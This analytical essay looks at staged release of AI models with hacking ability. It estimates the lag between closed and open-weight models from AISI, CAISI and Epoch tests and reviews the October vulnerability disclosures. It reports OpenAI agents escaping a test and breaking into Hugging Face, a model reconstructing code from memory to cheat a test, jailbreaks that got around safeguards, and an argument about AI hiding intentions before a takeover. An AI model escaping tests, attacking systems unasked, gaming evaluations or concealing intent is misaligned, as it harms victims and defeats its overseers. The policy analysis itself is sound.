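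A developer that has promised a release date can still hold the weights back. In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed the gpt-oss models about a week before their planned launch. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take. OpenAI released the weights the following month.

Postponing is harder for a company that depends on its reputation for openness. The business news site KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 2,000% between its listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention. Withholding the weights of GLM-5.2's successor after promising them would have disappointed investors as well as users. Z.ai published on the last day of its two weeks, and Moonshot published at its deadline.

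A developer that meets its release deadline may still have made a real decision, since its tests may have been reassuring. Moonshot at least had a comparison that supported publishing. It is harder to see Z.ai's choice as a real decision, because it published even though its own scores already showed a large increase over other open models.

A release date helps customers plan and gives defenders a deadline. A developer can keep those benefits by announcing the earliest date it might release the weights, along with the conditions for release. Moonshot could have promised to release the weights no earlier than 4 November, and only if a version retrained for hacking scored below the best open model on a test that outsiders could check. It could also have promised to publish the result either way, so that people would know the reason for any delay.

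### The case for open weights

All this assumes that open weights are worth more than API access, by 4 per period in the example. Even a modest benefit justifies publishing a model like Inkling, which seems to give attackers little they don't already have. If a model is more dangerous, the developer has to ask how much of that benefit it could provide without releasing the weights.

One benefit of publishing the weights is that outsiders can inspect the model. Every model reflects the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and Thinking Machines argues that open weights let others examine and revise these choices. A provider can offer part of this through supervised access to a model's internals, but the provider decides who gets access, and researchers have to trust that they are studying the same model the public uses. Someone with their own copy knows that nobody has changed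 it. Inspection is still limited, because most developers don't publish the training data.

People who use a model through an API always depend on the provider. Vonk likes local models because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. An API provider can promise long notice and dedicated capacity, but those promises don't bind a government, as users of Fable 5 found in June.

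Open weights don't make everyone fully independent. 问舟 (2026) calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, so most of its users will have to rent access from a hosting company. They still gain some independence because several companies can host the same weights, and a customer who loses access to one can move to another.

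Publishing the weights also helps researchers. Studies of open models have shown that refusals can depend on a single pattern in a model's activations, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A provider could support such work on its own servers, but somebody would have to approve each project before anyone knew the results. The same permanence that makes a bad release so harmful also lets other scientists repeat an experiment years later, when a provider may have retired the model. However, much of this research does not need the newest model, so a developer can support it by publishing a weaker one.

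Open weights can also help defenders. OpenAI turned its gpt-oss models into gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts content according to a policy the operator writes. A company can run it without sending its users' private messages to anyone. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems.

Z.ai makes the same argument more strongly. It credits the GLM models with finding over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious enough to rate as critical or high, and it has offered to scan the code of open-source maintainers. But Z.ai could run that scanning service without publishing the weights. Open weights mainly help defenders whose data is too sensitive to send to a provider, and defenders whom providers don't serve or wrongly reject.

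Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone whom vetting excluded, both defenders and the attackers it was meant to stop. A provider can reduce the number of excluded defenders by correcting mistaken refusals, serving more countries and offering free scans. As it reaches more defenders this way, publication becomes less necessary for defence but would still help attackers just as much.

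## Estimating when an equivalent model will be available

To decide how long a closed period should last, a developer needs to estimate when an equivalent model will appear, meaning one that can do the harmful task in question about as well. The lag is the time between when a closed model first has a capability and when an open-weight model does.

To measure a past lag, the developer picks a harmful task, finds the first closed model that could do it and the first open-weight model to match it, and subtracts the dates. The answer can change by months depending on what counts as a match and which dates the developer uses.

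For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, NIST reports. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, which would make the lag 111 days.

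But the best closed models completed the network in six or seven of ten attempts, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. If matching a model means succeeding as often as it does, Kimi K3 had not caught up, and the lag was longer than 111 days. For planning, it is usually safer to count the first success as a match, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

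The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1's release. A developer planning a closed period needs the 64-day figure, which measures how long that level of ability stayed closed, rather than the 93-day figure, which measures how dated the best open-weight model had become. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

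### The measurements for hacking

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the methods in detail.

AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep knowledge of security. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, where each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

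AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. No special effort was made to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag was probably a little shorter than AISI measured.

In the United States, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented servers. It combined several hacking tests into one score, using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. GLM-5.2's score was similar to Opus 4.6's, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

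Epoch AI's estimate looks longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI seems to count back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for nearly two months. Counting back from late August would have given a lag of about four to five months, so most of the apparent disagreement with AISI comes from the choice of date.

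| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months in October, about 4 to 5 when the weights came out |

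### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

In July, it was unclear whether open-weight models would keep up after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. By December, one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had kept up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

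*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each network. Both models used the same tools and had no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot had released it, through an API.

| Network | Defences and starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine and basic hardening; the model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10; step 19 on average |
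| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts; the model starts outside, facing one vulnerable website | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | No known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to bypass any safeguards. A successful run cost about $42 in API fees. An attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, still far less than hiring a skilled hacker.

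Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Both Doing Life networks contained a path that AISI had planted. The networks had no human or automated defenders, and AISI did not penalise the models for setting off alarms. An alert security team might well have stopped either model, but many small organisations don't have one.

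The Zero Energy results show how far ahead the best closed models still are. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### Two intervals of about five months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai probably published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later, on 28 August, or 140 days later if the earlier reported date of 25 August is right. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed 148 days later, on 4 November.

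The evidence that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview is mixed. Anthropic's researchers described GLM-5.3 as similarly capable, but it is five points behind on Epoch AI's index. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws, Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai also measured 78.0% for Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. Z.ai's way of running the test may therefore produce higher scores than CAISI's, in which case the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is larger than 2.8 points. Under a strict standard of equivalence, the lag would be more than 143 days.

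The match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 has better support because AISI tested both models in the same way. But AISI did not test them on building exploits. The 148-day lag is for attacking small, undefended networks, and the lag for exploiting a browser could be longer.

The two intervals differ by only five days, partly by luck, since each depends on when one company decided to publish. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for about 14 days after announcing it, and Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro back for slightly less, so these delays account for at most about a tenth of each interval. A developer could reasonably expect its next lag to be around five months, but two cases are too few to rule out three months or eight.

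### Why the estimates differ

The choice of task can change the estimate more than the choice of tester. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's results on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. By that measure, the open-weight GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos 5 in 80 days. But on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 was still more than 20 percentage points behind.

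Kimi K3 had an even clearer weakness. It beat GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench but never ran code of its own choice in any of the 41 tasks. A plausible but unproven explanation, suggested by The Decoder, is that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude. It would then have seen few examples of advanced hacking, because Claude's safeguards block those requests.

A model may also score well because it remembers the answers. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, and comparing that with the altered code can reveal the planted flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorization doesn't necessarily favour open-weight models, but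 it makes any test based on public code less reliable.

Private tests avoid some of this problem. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A developer that relied on Z.ai's comparison would have underestimated its lead.

The lag looks longer on Irregular's own attack scenarios. GLM-5.3's results there continued a progression that Irregular first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right match, the lag was more than eight months.

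#### Tools and computing budgets

The software around a model affects what it can do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems find a common flaw in websites. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code, which scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53 to 61%. In a test by Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, and Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's tools. An attacker can build such tools around a downloaded model, so an estimate based on testing the model alone may put the date of equivalence too late.

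Attackers can also let a model work for longer. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The study also found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind. At that pace, progress from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months.

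If open-weight models gain as much from a bigger budget, an attacker who spends five times as much could more than make up for the lag. That is a big assumption, because some models stop improving however long they run. A developer should still test open-weight models with a much larger budget than it used for its own.

#### Hardware and price

Few people own a machine that can run the best open-weight models. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters would fill the memory of more than five Nvidia H200 chips, a type CAISI has used to run GLM-5.2. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need about 20 such chips.

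These hardware requirements hardly lengthen the lag for someone who rents access to a hosted model. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company might notice the attack and close the account, so hardware costs delay people who need to work unobserved more than those who can rent.

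#### Deliberate filtering

An open-weight developer can deliberately lengthen the lag, as Moonshot tried to do by filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the filtering also covered the simulated environments in which the model practised, but spared general coding skills. Kimi still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, though it might have done better without the filtering.

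Filtering delays an equivalent model only if every other capable developer of open-weight models also filters, but Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. Governments could require developers to hold back. In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help find software flaws. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, an equivalent model could take longer to appear if the final rules cover published weights.

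Even a complete halt to Chinese releases might extend the lag by only a few months, because American open-weight models would then set the limit. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure of general ability when its weights came out on 1 December.

### From the lag to the time defenders get

Defenders can use a closed model only after the developer gives them access. If the lag is *L* days and a defender waits *D* days for it, that defender has *L* − *D* days to work with the model before everyone can download an equivalent.

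Project Glasswing's launch partners got Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, so they had about 143 days. An organisation that joined at the beginning of June had 88 days left. A government order can also shorten this time. US companies on the Commerce Department's list lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days in June, which left them 134 of the 148 days.

A rival's closed model may also arrive before the open-weight one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's model was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles (70.5% to 65.6%) but much lower on building exploits (40.7% to 57.2%).

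OpenAI kept safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, so its release gave attackers less than an open-weight model would have. But a developer can't control how well a rival vets its users, blocks misuse or guards its weights. If *R* is the time until attackers can use a rival's equivalent model, defenders have *L* − *D* or *R* − *D* days, whichever is less.

Nobody knows *R* in advance, but a developer can allow for that uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is five months and there is a 10% chance each month that a rival's model becomes available to attackers. The chance that this doesn't happen in five months is 0.9⁵, or 59%. On average, defenders would get 3.7 full months before attackers had an equivalent model, or 2.8 if vetting used up the first month. A developer that planned five months of repairs would probably leave many of them unfinished.

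The developer can shorten *D* by vetting defenders before it announces the model. It could also let them start work while the model is still secret, giving them extra time that isn't counted in a lag measured from launch. But more people would then know about the model, so a leak would be more likely.

A developer staging a release could test each new open-weight model on the day it appears, or earlier if the model's developer offers an API first, as Moonshot did. It should not wait for others to confirm that an equivalent exists. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after the weights, and AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came 34 days after, so a developer that reacted only to such reports would have been several weeks late each time.

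The same method gives a rough forecast for today's closed models. GPT-6 Astra was available by 23 October, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent by late May 2027. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. A cautious developer would plan for a four-month lag, since its own defenders would suffer if the equivalent came earlier than planned.

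### Outside cybersecurity

Much less is known about the lag for other dangerous abilities. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them from its hacking tests. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail. Because a detailed answer can be wrong, the result is some evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but little evidence about its skill.

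Indexes of general ability are a poor guide to the lag in a particular subject, because averages can hide large differences between subjects. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months on its general index. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. GLM-5.3 is excellent at coding, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes its general knowledge as less impressive, and the model answered only 34% of questions correctly on one test of factual knowledge. Its lag may therefore be longer in biology than in hacking.

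In some parts of biology, there may be no lag. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's DNA designs rarely beat those of a freely available program, so keeping that model closed would not have denied anyone the better tool for that task. For troubleshooting laboratory work, a closed model might be weeks or years ahead. To find out, the developer would have to run its biology tests on each leading open-weight model and on specialist programs, with the same tools and effort it used for its own model.

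## Judging what staging still protects once an equivalent model exists

Once anyone can download an equivalent model, closing an attacker's account no longer denies them the capability. Staging may still be worthwhile, depending on the developer's purpose and who else has the capability. A developer may want to delay attackers, give defenders time, learn how people misuse the model, or remain able to stop a model that behaves badly on its own. The table compares these purposes across three kinds of release.

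| Purpose | The developer later publishes its own weights | A rival publishes an equivalent's weights | A rival offers a closed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay attackers | Ends for anyone who can run the model | Ends for the tasks that the rival's model does as well | Lasts while the rival's vetting and safeguards hold |
| Give defenders time | Ends on a date the developer chose | Ends on a date the rival chose, but finished repairs still protect people | Continues, perhaps for less time than planned |
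| Learn about misuse | Impossible on downloaded copies | Continues, but careful attackers leave | Continues at both companies |
| Stop a model that behaves badly | Impossible on downloaded copies, which have the same tendencies | Still possible for the developer's own model | Still possible at both companies |

### Delay and defence

A rival's open release may end the delay that staging provides for some tasks but not others. Vonk reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on building a complete attack from a known flaw in Chrome. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 failed them all. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. After August, keeping Mythos Preview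 closed therefore did little to hinder attackers who could run GLM-5.3 for these tasks.

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That seems right if winning means denying them access permanently, but a developer that only delays their access can still gain several months for repairs.

An open equivalent removes most of the reason for making defenders wait. While attackers had nothing like Mythos Preview, each extra organisation with access was another possible leak. Once GLM-5.3 was public, criminals had a similar model, but a clinic that failed Anthropic's vetting still couldn't use Mythos Preview. A developer should therefore release the functions that an open-weight model already matches as soon as its own tests confirm the match. It can keep restricting abilities that open-weight models don't yet match, such as the skill that let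 OpenAI's newest models break into AISI's hardest simulated network.

A rival's closed equivalent leaves more of the delay in place, because the rival can also vet users, block requests and withdraw its model. But attackers will look for the provider with the weaker safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which unlock many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can repair their safeguards, but until they do, a third company that withdraws the same capability may only send attackers to them.

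### Misuse that moves out of sight

A provider learns about misuse from the requests on its servers, and attackers can avoid those servers by running an open equivalent themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use private models to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. Anthropic could describe earlier campaigns of this kind because the attackers had used Claude. If they had run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, Anthropic would have seen none of their requests.

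Suppose 100 attackers use a closed model and its provider detects 90 of them. If 70 then move to private copies of an open-weight model, the provider will detect about 27 of the 30 who stay. It will report a 70% fall in misuse, even though the number of attackers has not changed. Those who stay are probably the least careful, so the provider learns less about the attackers it should worry about most.

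Developers learn more from monitored access before an equivalent model exists, because an attacker who wants the capability then has to risk detection. Even then, they learn less if they have promised a release date. An attacker who knows the weights will be public in two weeks can wait, and the developer may mistake the absence of attempts for a lack of interest.

### A model that itself behaves badly

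Staging keeps most of its value when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because an equivalent model can do the same harmful task but may not tend to do it unasked. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, other companies' models with similar hacking skills were not involved, so OpenAI could protect the next victim by stopping its own agents.

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several signs of what such models can do. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* quotes the security firm Irregular, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in real products while trying to solve test problems. In August, Lambert's *Lessons from the hacks* (2026) described a "recent run of cyberattacks by in-development frontier models". Keeping these models closed did not prevent the attacks, but it left one company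 able to end them.

If OpenAI had published the weights before discovering the behaviour, every copy would have had the same tendency, and somebody would have had to stop each one separately. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed assume that bad actors don't have the weights. Even well-meaning users might not notice their copy misbehaving or know how to contain it.

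*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes the danger of an AI takeover from ordinary crime. If criminals use open-weight models to hack people, victims suffer, but society can respond as evidence comes in. A superintelligent system planning to seize control would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. The argument depends on how likely one thinks such a system is, but it explains why someone can be relaxed about GLM-5.3 and still want developers to keep future models where they can switch them off.

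### "More or less fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that staging Mythos was unnecessary. If Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, he wrote, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release.

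In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious flaws became public later that month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also listed the predictions he had been answering, including podcaster Rob Wiblin's April remark that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster".

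Lambert is right that people who predicted disaster should say what would prove them wrong. But GLM-5.3's release is a poor test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had by then spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and other models to find and repair flaws. If little went wrong in September, that may be because the delay worked. Anthropic can't prove this from a quiet September either, since we would expect the same if the model had never been very dangerous.

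The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence too. Suppose criminals used it in 20 serious attacks, and investigators had a 5% chance of identifying the model in each. There would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that they identified it in none of them. Criminals who run the model privately leave no account records, so 5% may be too high.

Lambert also points out that an attack requires more than a flaw. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could steal a visitor's files, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it. This is a good reason to expect less harm than test results suggest, but it applies less to flaws in servers, which attackers can reach directly.

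### The October disclosures

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider take over a server. Researchers called them PHP2Shell. That same week GitLab, whose software many companies use to store their code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the GitLab flaw affected 12 years of releases. People soon called the month "Black October", and some blamed open-weight models.

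PHP2Shell's history doesn't support that. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The security team knew of no practical way to attack it and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled. The security company Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported it on 24 August.

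Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz used that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both models are closed. All three teams made their first reports before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. OpenAI presents the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do, but Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

Attackers exploited the flaws before many website owners could protect themselves. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. The fixes came out about a day after the leak, and Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. They may have used an open-weight model, a closed one or their own skill. Many sites went offline that week, but Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that their operators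 had switched them off as a precaution, so the outages do not show that anyone had hacked them.

The table separates events that clearly involved an open-weight model from those that merely happened after one became available.

| Event | What happened | Part played by an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company | None in the attack; GLM-5.2 helped the investigation |
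| Breach at DIVD, a Dutch group that reports software flaws | An AI agent got in through two unknown flaws | Unproven |
| PHP2Shell | Researchers found the flaws with closed models; attackers exploited them after a leak | None in the discovery, unproven in the attacks |
| GitLab flaw | Someone tried to use it against the Linux project Alpine | Unproven |
| Epoch AI's Firefox experiment | GLM-5.3 built working attacks from public fixes | Certain, but researchers ran it in a controlled setting |

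*AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent took full control of a DIVD server within seconds and then moved on to other services. In the attempted attack on Alpine, a repair was incomplete. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that Alpine had updated GitLab, but the update alone left the flaw open in another piece of software on the same server. Neither event is evidence against open weights unless somebody shows which model the attacker used.

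Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated summary of an AI newsletter, reports that Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China for attacks on accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. Microsoft said the group had used an open framework for AI-driven break-in tests. Such a framework is software that directs a model, and the model may be closed, so this doesn't show that the attackers used an open model. The summary also relays a count by the AI researcher Joshua Achiam, who found that only about four of 16 major incidents had occurred that week. The rest were older discoveries that became public together. The monthly number of newly catalogued flaws had reportedly risen from about 4,000 to 15,000 since April, a rise that began well before GLM-5.3 existed.

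Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ordinary ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a real account (Hinton, 2026, *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them*). Most recent state-backed incidents relied on known flaws rather than on an autonomous AI attack. A good deal of harm would therefore happen with or without a new model, although AI can help attackers exploit known flaws faster.

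What happened in October partly supports both sides of the argument about April. PHP2Shell shows that severe flaws remained after six months of Glasswing, so attackers would have had plenty to look for if Mythos had been open. But the PHP Foundation had scanned the code with Mythos earlier in the year and says the full danger became clear only from the later reports, so attackers with the same model might have missed it too.

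### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic has argued both that staging worked and that equivalent models can make a restriction pointless. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models. In June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do what the disputed jailbreak had made Fable 5 do.

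The two arguments are compatible if one compares models task by task. The jailbreak was used to find simple flaws that people already knew about, and many models could do that. Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview rested largely on the model's skill at building attacks. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests made up mostly of attack-building tasks, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

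Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its launch without a catastrophe is weak evidence of what an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have done.

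In June, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use. Z.ai could make a similar argument for its next model by comparing it with GLM-5.3. Anthropic's lead was also short in some respects. By 23 June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI offered that model only to verified defenders, so its release reduced Anthropic's lead without giving every attacker an equivalent.

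### Brockman's warning and Delangue's defence

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with such models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The October evidence supports Brockman's warning only indirectly. GPT-5.6 Sol helped researchers find flaws that affected much of the web, and they kept the details private while PHP prepared a fix. A criminal who found the same flaws with an open-weight model would have had no reason to do the same, but nobody has shown that a criminal found them.

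Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, draws the opposite lesson from the break-in, which his company investigated with GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, he says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* says that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can use. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also stresses that closed models' safeguards blocked the investigation.

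Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Alpine's half-finished repair supports his view. A defensive tool protects only the organisations that install it. But the break-in is direct evidence that an open-weight model helped a victim, while the claim that GLM-5.3 has harmed anyone is still based on tests. No closed provider gave the same help, though one with an emergency desk could have.

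### When some of the harm would happen anyway

In the earlier two-period example, waiting gave up benefits worth 4 and avoided an expected loss of 10. Now suppose an equivalent model exists, and a share *q* of the loss would happen even if the developer kept its own model closed, because attackers would use the equivalent model instead. Waiting then avoids a loss of only (1 − *q*) × 10. It still gives up benefits worth 4, so it breaks even when *q* is 0.6.

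An equivalent open-weight model also provides some of the benefits of openness. Researchers can study it, companies can run it privately, and defenders can use it without anyone's approval. If it is already public and provides the same share *q* of those benefits, the loss from waiting is (1 − *q*) × 4 instead of 4. The last column of the table uses this smaller loss.

| *q* | Loss avoided by waiting | Net gain if waiting costs 4 | Net gain if the equivalent also supplies a share *q* of the benefits |
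|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −3 | 0.6 |

In the last column, waiting always has some value, though less and less. A developer that says its release would do no harm because an equivalent exists should therefore explain why the release would still do much good. For example, its model might be much cheaper to run, or better at languages the other handles badly. The developer may also lose customers to the rival while it waits, but that mostly hurts the company, not society.

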